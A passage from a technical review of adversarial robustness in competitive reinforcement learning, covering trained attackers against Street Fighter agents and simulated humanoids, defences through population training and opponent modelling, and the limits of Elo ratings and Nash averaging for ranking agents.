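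Training against other learners seems to make agents slightly harder to exploit. Nine of the ten attackers against these agents won less often than the attacker against the pretrained policy on the same side. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion but add that no method came close to an equilibrium.

The attack test may be unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play, because it freezes a single policy, while these methods are meant to produce a mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each of the three policies loses every game to the right opponent, but the equal mixture can't be exploited. Ding's (2026) Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints the Street Fighter results unchanged, but also tests whole mixtures in six simpler video games. A trained attacker still came out ahead of PSRO's mixture in five of them, so testing a single policy probably explains only part of the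 poor result in Street Fighter.

### Converting the win rates

Li and colleagues report the attacker's win rate as exploitability, so an agent that nobody can exploit scores about 0.5 instead of 0. The table converts their figures to net exploitability, assuming draws are rare, and averages the two sides of the screen to cancel any advantage one side may have.

| Method | Average Elo | Net exploitability, left | Net exploitability, right | Average |
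|---|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 1593 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| PSRO | 1390 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Independent learning | 1123 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1115 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Two-timescale learning | 1000 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Pretrained policy | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Average exploitability differs by only 0.03 across four of the methods. These four include league training, which has the highest average Elo rating, and two-timescale learning, which has the lowest, almost 600 points behind. The exploitability figures are lower bounds because they were measured with trained attackers.

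League training's 0.88 isn't directly comparable with the 0.11 that S2C, the winning method, had in the robot touchdown game, because the games and the opponents differ. Each Street Fighter attacker trained against one frozen agent, while S2C's opponents came from a fixed pool.

The Street Fighter ratings show that testing an agent against a pool of opponents can fail to reveal a serious weakness. The strongest right-side opponent in the pool, the built-in computer player, is rated 1541. The league's left-side agent is rated 141 points higher, so the formula predicts that it will win about 69% of games even against that opponent. If the predictions are right, no opponent in the pool beats the agent more than half the time, and its pool exploitability is zero. An attacker trained against it nevertheless reached at least 0.88. S2C could have a similar weakness despite its low figure, although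 these results can't show that it does.

League training includes attackers, but the final agent still wasn't robust. In a snapshot from the middle of training, the right-side main exploiter beat every saved version of the left-side main agent with high probability. The current left-side main agent, however, had a high win rate against every right-side agent except the current right-side main agent. It had apparently learned to handle the attacks in the league, but a new attacker can look for different ones.

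### Human and built-in opponents

People also found ways to beat the agents. Li and colleagues report that the agents blocked when a human player attacked, but lost fairly consistently to a simple routine of defending and adding well-timed low kicks. They illustrate the routine but don't measure how often it wins. Still, the example shows that the agents' weaknesses aren't limited to strange sequences of button presses that only a learning algorithm would find.

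The built-in opponents had higher ratings than nine of the ten best learned agents on their own side. The exception was the league's left-side agent. This is surprising because all the methods started from a policy that had been trained against the hardest built-in opponent. The agents may have lost some of their skill against that opponent while training against each other.

The built-in opponent can also be exploited despite its high rating. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained PPO agents against the built-in Ryu on the same platform, varying how long an agent had to keep to each action before choosing another. An agent that chose every four frames won 74 of 100 test games, and one that chose every eight frames, the platform's default, won 89. Agents that chose every 16 frames or once a second won all 100.

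One agent, analyzed in detail, mostly repeated the same few moves. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such tactics are easier to learn when each decision lasts longer. These tactics work only against particular opponents. The agent that chose an action once a second won 70% of its games against another character, Ken, but at most 15% against each of the ten others.

These results also suggest that the standard attacker can miss easy wins. If the attackers used against the learned agents made a decision every eight frames, the default, attackers that decided less often might have won even more. Testing several decision intervals would take little extra work, but Nguyen and colleagues did so only against scripted opponents.

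### A faster attacker

An ordinary attacker may have to play a whole match before it learns whether its tactics worked. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it earlier feedback by using the victim's own estimate of how well the match is going. Before the match ends, the attacker's reward at each step is

r − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where r is the ordinary reward and Q(s′, a) is how much the victim expects to earn if it takes action a in the next situation s′. The maximum runs over the victim's actions, γ gives later rewards less weight, and α controls how much the attacker relies on the victim's estimate. If α is 0.01 and a blow lowers that estimate by 10 points, the attacker gains about 0.1 at once. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant, so that an attacker can't collect rewards forever by prolonging the match.

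They tested the method in the sword-fighting game *For Honor*, using a small version of league training with one main agent and one exploiter. An exploiter succeeded when it won 85% of its games against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, 16 of the new exploiters succeeded, compared with 13 ordinary ones. But in the arcade game Boxing, rewarding the attacker for each hit worked better.

An attacker that relies on the victim's judgement can miss weaknesses that exist because the victim misjudges a situation. AlphaZero, for example, passed on a nearly full Go board, expecting to win, and lost. Its estimates would have steered an attacker away from that position. In a Connect 4 test against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, an attacker that relied entirely on the opponent's evaluation failed to learn, while one that gave it a weight of 0.01 learned quickly. It is therefore safer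 to pair an attacker that uses the victim's estimates with an ordinary one.

Bairamian and colleagues call the main agent from their new league the most robust because it won 66% to 80% of its games against main agents from three other leagues. The same inference fails in Street Fighter, where a good record against a few rivals does little to predict how an agent will do against a dedicated attacker. The 16 successful exploiters also show that the main agent continued to have weaknesses as it trained.

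### Later attempts to withstand an attacker

No Street Fighter agent since Li and colleagues' study appears to have limited a trained attacker to winning about half of its games. Later work often measures something else. For example, *Orak* (2025), a set of video games for testing language models, evaluates them in *Street Fighter III* by Elo ratings from pairwise matches and by how many built-in opponents they can beat in a row.

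The best results against attackers come from simpler games. Ding describes Nash-DQN, which estimates the payoff of every pair of actions and calculates an equilibrium from these estimates at each step. In five of six video games, including Pong and Boxing, its best agent held a trained attacker to a score of zero or less. When Ding trained the attackers for five times as long, the attacker in the basketball game Double Dunk scored above zero.

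Some of these attackers were clearly weak. In Boxing, the attacker lost by about 90 points, whereas a copy of the victim would have broken even on average. Ding also tested the attacker against perfect players in two small random games, where it scored just below zero, as it should. This shows that the attacker can play sensibly against an opponent with no weaknesses, but not that it can find a rare weakness in an imperfect one.

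The test exposed a failure that ordinary matches could easily miss. One self-play agent in Boxing learned to hide in a corner, where an average opponent might never find it. Once an attacker learned to reach the corner, it scored 99 against the self-play agent, compared with −90 against Nash-DQN.

In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) found a similar mismatch between match results and exploitability in a simple fighting game. They trained five agents with each of four methods and then trained three attackers against each agent. EMAgnet, which keeps a policy close to a running average of its own past versions, beat two versions of PPO in direct matches. Attackers exploited EMAgnet more consistently than either version of PPO, but these differences were not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that EMAgnet is more exploitable.

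Prioritised fictitious self-play, which practises more often against saved opponents that it tends to lose to, won most often in direct matches. Against attackers, it lost significantly less often than EMAgnet and drew more often, though both p-values were only just below 0.05, and it still won few games. McDonald and colleagues also noticed that agents from all four methods became less likely to attack an opponent that stood still as training went on. A draw scores 0 and a loss scores −10, so an agent can lower its measured exploitability by avoiding fights, even if it never learns to beat the attacker.

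## Simulated humanoids: opponents that make an agent fall

A simulated robot with legs can lose by falling over, unlike a Street Fighter character, which an attacker has to beat by fighting. An opponent may be able to make the robot fall without touching it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoids, and some attackers won by lying on the ground in contorted positions.

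### The games and the win rates

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An earlier project built the games and published the trained agents that Gleave and colleagues used as victims.

| Game | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner wins by reaching a line, a blocker by stopping it | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker wins by scoring a penalty, a goalkeeper by preventing it | 3 kickers |
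| Sumo Humans | By still standing after the opponent has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 |

The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by playing against older versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained with PPO for only 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could play any number of games against the frozen victim but had no access to the internals of the victim's network. The attacker's only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

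In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. The trained attacker never stood up, yet it beat the runner in 86%, which lowered the runner's net win rate from 0.06 to −0.72. The game is asymmetric and nobody knows its value, so these figures don't give the runner's own exploitability. But the blocking side gains 0.78 by switching to the attacker's policy, so the exploitabilities of the runner and the ordinary blocker, which would sum to zero at an equilibrium, must add up to at least 0.78.

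In Sumo Humans, an attacker would lose at once if it lay down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. This game is symmetric, so that victim's exploitability is at least 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best published agents did. It is therefore worth testing a victim against both existing agents and a dedicated attacker, and reporting the larger result.

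Under the original sumo rules, a game was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so an attacker could win without touching its opponent.

### Why the victims fall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims would lose to any unfamiliar opponent, using one that moved at random and one that lay limp. These opponents won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. Most victims can therefore handle unfamiliar behaviour that isn't optimised to beat them.

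In a more revealing test, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from the victim by replacing the victim's information about its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often each blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

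A blind runner does worse than a normal one against an ordinary blocker, but the attacker almost never beats it. The attacker therefore beats the normal runner through what it sees, not by getting in its way. The runners' ranking also depends on their opponents, since the normal runner would have a higher Elo rating than the blind one in a tournament with only ordinary blockers but a lower rating in one with only such attackers.

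Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the 128 hidden units in the victim's network at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activity recorded against one ordinary opponent, then calculated how probable the activity in other games was under that model. Activity against the trained attacker was the least probable. In a two-dimensional map of one kicker's activity, games against the attacker formed a separate, more scattered cloud.

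Unusual activity can't be the whole explanation, though. Activity against the random opponent was nearly as improbable, yet that opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary opponents produced activity as improbable as the random one did, so a detector that flagged unusual activity would often raise false alarms. The test with the blind runner is stronger evidence because it changes only what the victim sees.

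Attackers did badly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of the numbers the victim observes, and an ant has only 15 numbers for its joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### What a safe rate leaves open

If a fall counts as a safety violation, the sumo victim that fell in 88% of games had a safe rate of at most 12% against its attacker, even though the same policy had played normally against other opponents. A safe rate measured against ordinary opponents is an average over those opponents, so it sets no lower limit on the safe rate against an opponent trained to cause falls. This limitation applies to the 90% safe rate that S2C, the winning method, achieved in the robot touchdown game.

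Exploitability sets only a loose limit on how often an opponent can make an agent commit a violation. Suppose a symmetric game counts every violation as a loss for the player at fault. If a policy's true exploitability is e, no opponent can win more than (1 + e)/2 of the games, or make the agent commit violations in more than that share of them. This limit is 50% even when exploitability is zero, and pool exploitability doesn't guarantee even that.

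An attacker trained to win will cause falls only if that is the easiest way to win. Finding the lowest safe rate requires an attacker whose reward depends on violations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained such attackers against walking robots in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They point out that a robot's reward often depends mostly on performance, such as how accurately it keeps to a commanded speed, so an attacker that minimises this reward may just slow the robot down.

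The touchdown robots have a protection that the humanoids lacked, because Wu and colleagues trained S2C's safety filter against an adversary whose only aim was to make the robot violate a rule. This probably makes S2C harder to topple. But the filter also relies on neural networks that take the opponent into account, and an opponent might cause errors in these too.

### Training the victim against its attackers

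The obvious fix is to train the victim against the attacker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the attacker's win rate fell to about 10%. However, a runner trained only against the attacker could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, but it still lost 57% of games to the ordinary blocker, up from just under half before this training.

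Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired runners. These attackers won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying in the runner's path and tripping it rather than confusing it from a distance. The repair had apparently removed one weakness and left another. The researchers found the change in tactics somewhat encouraging and suggested training against a larger and more varied set of opponents.

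Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested that suggestion in two simpler games. The agent they wanted to protect trained against n opponents that differed only in their random seeds. Training alternated between the opponents and the protected agent. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the procedure takes n + 1 times as much training as self-play.

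In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam. Czempin and Gleave trained agents in this game with 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. They trained each victim for 25 million steps and each attacker for up to 50 million, with five victims per setting and three attackers per victim. The average attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to outscore self-play agents, and almost twice as many to outscore agents that had trained with 80 opponents.

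Training with 80 opponents takes 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion, steps, but it adds fewer than 15 million steps to the attacker's training. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the protected agents on average, while attackers against self-play agents got worse after 20 million steps. At the end of the experiment, the self-play agents therefore looked less exploitable than the protected ones. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable attacker training. Keeping each attacker's best saved version would reduce the problem, since a later decline in the attacker doesn't make the victim any stronger.

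The defence worked better in Simple Push, where a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. At first, no attack succeeded. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send symbols that the other could see but that had no effect on play, so a perfect player would ignore them. Attacks worked with 50 or more possible symbols but failed with 10. This supports the idea that agents become easier to confuse when opponents control more of what the agents observe, without relying on a comparison between two-legged and four-legged bodies.

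With 50 symbols, an attacker in the defender's role earned almost twice as much against an aggressor trained by self-play as that aggressor's normal opponent did. Against aggressors trained with a population of opponents, an attacker trained for as many steps as the victim earned only about as much as a normal opponent. Two opponents were enough, and increasing the number to 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear benefit. Attackers that trained for twice as long gained a modest advantage.

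Czempin and Gleave suspect that the population size needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows. They argue that training a population that large may be acceptable if an agent's owner can limit how often outsiders play against it. Neither game involves balance or falling, so the results don't show how many opponents a humanoid would need.

### Agents that adapt to their opponent

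The victims so far were frozen. An agent that kept learning might escape an attacker, but adapting to one opponent can make the agent easier for another to exploit. Suppose an agent that chooses uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors meets the player from the beginning, who plays rock half the time. If the agent switches to always playing paper, it earns 0.25 per game against this player, but its exploitability rises from 0 to 1 because it now loses every game to scissors. If it plays paper in half of its games and keeps choosing at random in the rest, it earns 0.125 per game and has an exploitability of 0.5.

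In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) looked for a better compromise in two MuJoCo tasks. Each task uses a single simulated body, a swimmer or an ant. One agent controls some of the body's joints and tries to move it forward, while the opponent controls the others and tries to move it backward.

The test uses two attackers. The first is trained against the agent and then frozen, and the agent adapts to it using only a recording of ten episodes against it. Meanwhile, a copy of this attacker continues to learn and looks for weaknesses that the adaptation creates. The agent's results against the frozen attacker measure adaptation, and those against the learning attacker measure robustness.

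The agent adapts by building a model of its opponent and practising against it. If the model only imitates the recording, the agent specialises too much. Shen and How therefore start from Bayes' theorem:

p(σ | D) ∝ p₀(σ) × p(D | σ),

where σ is the opponent's policy and D is the recorded play. The term p(D | σ) favours policies that would have produced the recording. The prior p₀(σ) favours policies that an equilibrium opponent might use. Since nobody knows the equilibrium, Shen and How substitute an ensemble of five opponents from earlier training. In practice, they train one model that has to imitate the recording and also behave like the ensemble. They add a reward for beating the agent, so that the model keeps finding new weaknesses for the agent to correct.

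The scores below compare this method with two extremes. By definition, an agent trained directly against the fixed attacker has an adaptation score of 1 and a robustness score of 0, and an agent trained only against the ensemble has the reverse. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

| What the agent trains against | Adaptation, swimmer | Robustness, swimmer | Adaptation, ant | Robustness, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
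| Fixed attacker | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full opponent model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Model without the ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model without imitation | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Model without the reward for beating the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The full model gets at least half of the possible benefit of adapting and keeps most or all of the robustness. Without the ensemble term, the agent adapts slightly better but becomes far more exploitable. The reward for beating the agent makes a large difference only for the ant. These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because Shen and How chose the weights of the terms using results against the same two attackers.

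The learning attacker also couldn't influence the recording. An opponent might, for example, play rock until the agent switches to paper, then play scissors. Testing for this strategy would require an attacker rewarded over the whole period of adaptation, including the games in which it leads the agent to switch.

Shen and How use "safe" to mean hard to exploit, whereas in safe reinforcement learning it means obeying safety rules. Their payoff measures how far the body moves, not whether it falls or collides, so an agent could be safe in their sense and still damage itself in every episode. The two meanings are closer in the touchdown game, where violating a safety rule loses the game, but they still differ.

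### Attacks on newer robots

Attacks have become more sophisticated since 2019. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write reward functions for attackers in the same humanoid games. GPT-4o wrote four at a time, picked the best after a short training run with each, and used the results to write the next four. The reward for sumo included bonuses for making the victim unsteady. The attackers then trained further, with extra rewards at moments when a mistake would be most damaging to the victim.

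| Game | Attacker rewarded only for winning | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 91% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The middle column is a rerun of Gleave and colleagues' attack, which originally won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 45% to 88% in Sumo Humans. The new attacker's 85% only matches the original result.

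Jiang and colleagues also measured how much timing matters. When they replaced the sumo victim's actions with random ones at moments their method chose, the victim's failure rate rose from 65% to 88%. The same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 68%. An opponent can't change the victim's actions directly, but it can try to disturb the victim at the moments the method chose.

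Researchers have also attacked controllers for real robot models, though usually not through an opposing player. Shi and colleagues attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by altering its commands and its sense of orientation and by pushing it. Although they kept these disturbances smooth and within realistic limits, the robot could still fall on flat ground, even with a controller that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. They confirmed the weakness on a physical robot, without the pushes. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies a similar idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid. It trains an attacker to disturb the robot's sensors and motors at only a few critical moments, then uses the attacks for training.

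Shi and colleagues also found that training an agent to resist one attack can leave it vulnerable to others, as had happened with the humanoids. In a simpler simulated test, they trained a walking robot to withstand an attacker that could push it sideways in only one direction. A new attacker that could push from either side made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the robot hadn't practised against.

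Newer contests use current robots. *HARL-A* (2025) provides sumo and soccer games for ANYmal and other robots. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained G1 humanoids to box and ran the policies on two physical robots. Its bouts end when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, so an attacker couldn't use the kneeling trick from Sumo Humans.

Yin and colleagues' boxer chooses among movements learned from about half an hour of motion data, half recorded from professional boxers and half mirrored from those recordings. This makes it much less likely to lose its balance. It won 68.5% of its bouts against the strongest alternative and every bout against a version that learned to control each joint directly. Yin and colleagues also argue that their training approximates an equilibrium if each update is close to a best response, but they didn't test this by training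 an attacker against the finished boxer. Most of its strongest rivals use the same recorded movements, so they had little chance to discover the kind of contorted posture that defeated the older humanoids. An attacker that controlled its joints directly could search for one, as long as it stayed on its feet.

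## How the choice of opponents changes an Elo rating

An agent's Elo rating depends on its opponents as well as on the agent itself. If a researcher adds agents to the pool or removes them, the other agents' ratings can change even though they play exactly as before.

### Copies of one agent

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three agents. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. There is no cycle, so A is the strongest and C the weakest.

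If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C. The predicted scores are 0.67 for A against B, 0.64 for B against C and 0.78 for A against C, and each is wrong by about 0.12. The errors are the same size because the fit must reproduce each agent's total score. If A does worse than predicted against B, it must do better than predicted against C by the same amount.

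The table shows the refitted ratings, calculated from the three win rates, after adding copies of B. These copies play one another evenly and have the same results as B against A and C.

| Number of Bs | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C | Predicted score, A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 99 | 221 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 69 | 47 | 116 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 54 | 33 | 88 | 0.62 |
| Very many | 35 | 14 | 49 | 0.57 |

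With ten copies of B, A still beats C in 90% of their games, but its Elo lead over C falls from 221 points to 88, and its predicted score against C is too low by 0.28. Games against B now have ten times as much weight in the fit, so the predictions for those games improve while the prediction for A against C gets worse. Lanctot and colleagues give a lead of 98 points and a predicted score of 0.631 for ten copies. Those two figures don't quite match each other, but they show the same effect.

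Adding copies of an agent can also change the order of the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B more wins and A more losses. The refitted ratings put B about 180 points above A and predict that B will win 74% of their games, although B wins only about 1%.

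Researchers rarely enter exact copies of an agent, but they often enter several versions of one method. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed. The paper fixes one baseline at 1000 points, which sets a reference point but doesn't stop the gaps between agents' ratings from changing. It therefore presents Elo ratings only as supplementary information.

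### Strengths that don't add

Copies matter in these examples because the Elo formula assumes that strengths add. If A is 35 points stronger than B, and B is 14 points stronger than C, A has to be 49 points stronger than C. In terms of win probabilities, the condition is

L(A, B) + L(B, C) = L(A, C),

where L(A, B) is the log-odds that A beats B, or log(p / (1 − p)) if A's probability of winning is p. One unit of log-odds corresponds to about 174 Elo points. In the first example, the win rates of 55% and 52% correspond to leads of 35 and 14 points, but A's 90% against C corresponds to 382 points instead of 49.

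When the condition holds for every group of three agents, one set of ratings matches every result exactly. Adding copies of an agent then doesn't change the ratings, because the same ratings also match the games against the copies.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo ratings can put agents in the wrong order even without copies or cycles. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each of players 2 and 3, and player 2 wins 95% of its games against player 3. Player 1 has a winning record against both opponents, but its average score is only 0.55, compared with 0.70 for player 2. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by average score, so player 2 comes first. Its fitted rating is 77 points higher than player 1's, which predicts that it will win 61% of their games, although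 it wins only 45%.

More generally, let γ be player 1's probability of beating either opponent and δ player 2's probability of beating player 3. Player 1's total score is 2γ and player 2's is 1 − γ + δ, so player 2 is wrongly rated above player 1 whenever δ > 3γ − 1. This can't happen if player 1 wins at least two thirds of its games.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds that player i beats player j are then

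vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. If every player has a consistency of 1, the model is the same as Elo. The results of A, B and C fit exactly if consistency is 1 for A and C and 0.13 for B. The gaps in strength are then equivalent to 273 points between A and B and 109 between B and C, which add up to the required 382. B's low consistency shrinks the expected gaps to 35 points between A and B and 14 between B and C. But two numbers per player can fit any results among three players, so this exact fit isn't evidence for the model.

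In a better test, Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in simulated games and predicted them from the rest. They made these games by blending the log-odds of a game in which strengths add and those of a purely cyclic game. The table converts their published errors to typical (root-mean-square) errors in the predicted win probability.

| Additive share of the blend | Elo | One strength and one consistency per player | Two such pairs per player |
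|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Using a single pair of numbers hardly improves on Elo when at least half of the blend is additive. Using two pairs improves on Elo much more, but no longer gives a simple ranking.

In real games between computer players, the new score predicted hidden results better than Elo on average. The improvement was largest in games with strong cycles, such as Kuhn poker, a miniature card game. Extra numbers did not improve the predictions in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues couldn't explain why.

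They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II between people. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every player's consistency was positive, which means that the fitted results contained no cycles. The StarCraft results looked less orderly, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. Pairs with so many games tend to be elite players, so these results provide little evidence about beginners.

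### Cycles and schedules

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that, even when results form a cycle, there is exactly one set of Elo ratings at which the next game isn't expected to change any player's rating. The proof assumes that the win probabilities and the schedule stay fixed, and that the schedule links every pair of players, directly or through other players.

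They also prove that where the ratings settle depends on the schedule of matches unless strengths add. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 76% of games, which corresponds to a lead of 200 points. If the only matches are A against B and B against C, A ends up 200 points above B and 400 above C. If the only matches are B against C and C against A, B ends up 400 points above A. If every pair plays equally often, all three ratings are equal. Playing more games reduces the noise in each set of ratings but doesn't bring the three sets closer together.

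Hamilton and colleagues measure how cyclic a game is by splitting its log-odds into two parts. The additive part uses each agent's average log-odds over the whole pool, including 0 against itself, as its strength, and takes the differences between these strengths. The cyclic part is whatever remains. The size of each part is the square root of its summed squares over all ordered pairs of agents, and the measure is

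I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the additive part).

A value of I above 1 means the game is mostly cyclic. For the 76% cycle, the sizes are 2.82 and 0, so I is 3.82. For the first example, with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90%, the sizes are 1.56 and 2.70, so I is 0.69. Elo predictions in that example were wrong by 0.12 with one copy of B and by up to 0.28 with ten, so a value below 1 doesn't guarantee accurate ratings.

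The measure needs a good estimate of the win rate for every pairing, and it fails if one agent always beats another. In simulations with three players, close estimates took more than 1,000 games per pair. The touchdown tournament had 3,900 games per pair of methods, and Wu and colleagues published the full grid of win rates, so researchers could calculate the measure for that tournament.

### Ratings that handle cycles or copies

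Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each agent an ordinary rating r and a position (x, y) on a map. The log-odds that agent i beats agent j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

The sum of the last two terms is positive if the shorter way round the map's centre from i to j is anticlockwise. Three agents spaced evenly around the centre can therefore form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Additional pairs of coordinates can describe more complicated cycles.

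Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. The three were the older program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network to judge positions and the other using a policy network to choose moves.

| Match | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
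| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo gets all three right. Some improvement was expected, because multidimensional Elo uses up to three numbers per program to describe only 28 pairings. But it was also more accurate on held-out results in Bertrand and colleagues' purely cyclic game, with a typical error of 0.07 compared with 0.28 for Elo. Lanctot and colleagues point out that adding copies of a program can still change multidimensional Elo ratings.

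Nash averaging, from the same paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, deals with copies by changing how much each opponent counts. It uses a game in which two managers each choose a mixture of agents from the pool to play against the other's, and each tries to maximize the average log-odds of winning. In equilibrium, they choose a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's score is its average log-odds of winning against this mixture.

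In the 99% cycle with two copies of C, A and B each get a weight of one third, and the two Cs share the other third. All four agents score 0, so B no longer looks better than A. In the example with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90%, A gets all the weight because it beats both of the others. B then scores the equivalent of 35 Elo points below A, and C 382 below, however many copies of B there are. But the games between B and C no longer affect the scores.

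Concentrating the weight on a few agents can make the scores unstable. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, an arbitrarily small change in the results shifts all the weight to one agent and lowers another agent's score by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the method to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight. When they added a random player and human scores, the weight moved to a set of four games that included only one of the original four.

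Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting methods, which treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents. They recommend maximal lotteries, which find a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats in pairwise votes. This method resembles Nash averaging but uses the difference in votes instead of log-odds. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation gives a full ranking. In the example with 55%, 52% and 90%, the order is A, B, C, no matter how many copies of B enter.

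Only three of the nine voting methods compared guarantee that adding copies of an agent won't affect the result: maximal lotteries, ranked pairs and the Schulze method. Other voting methods predicted results better than Elo in a test on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, but only approval voting and Copeland's method had a significant advantage, and neither offers this guarantee. Voting also ranks agents without predicting how often one will beat another.

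A guarantee about copies doesn't remove sampling error. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents and compared how well several algorithms ranked the original eight. Ranking errors generally rose, though part of the increase may come from having twice as many agents to evaluate.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extends ratings that are unaffected by copied strategies to games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a strategy for each player from a known joint distribution, and no player can expect to gain by ignoring the referee and always using one particular strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the expected gain from switching to it, which is zero or negative in equilibrium.

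Many such equilibria may exist. Marris and colleagues choose among them by making the largest gain as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change any ratings, because the copy offers the same gain as the original.

In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averages apart from a constant, so they would add nothing to Nash averages in an analysis of wins and losses in the touchdown game. They could help if the game's designers penalised a robot for falling without giving its opponent an equal reward, because the game would no longer be zero-sum.

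No rating method can reveal an opponent that is missing from the pool. If a pool contains only rock and paper, every method described here ranks paper first. When Marris and colleagues left out the agents that mostly play scissors in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper became the dominant choice.

Adding a missing opponent to the pool affects Elo ratings and Nash averaging differently. Suppose an attacker trained against a strong Go program beats it but loses to amateurs, whom the program would easily beat. In a large pool, adding this attacker would barely change the program's Elo rating. In a pool of only the program, the attacker and an amateur, Nash averaging would give all three the same score. That score would reflect the program's weakness, but not how much better it is than an amateur against ordinary opponents.

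### Tournaments of safe learning methods

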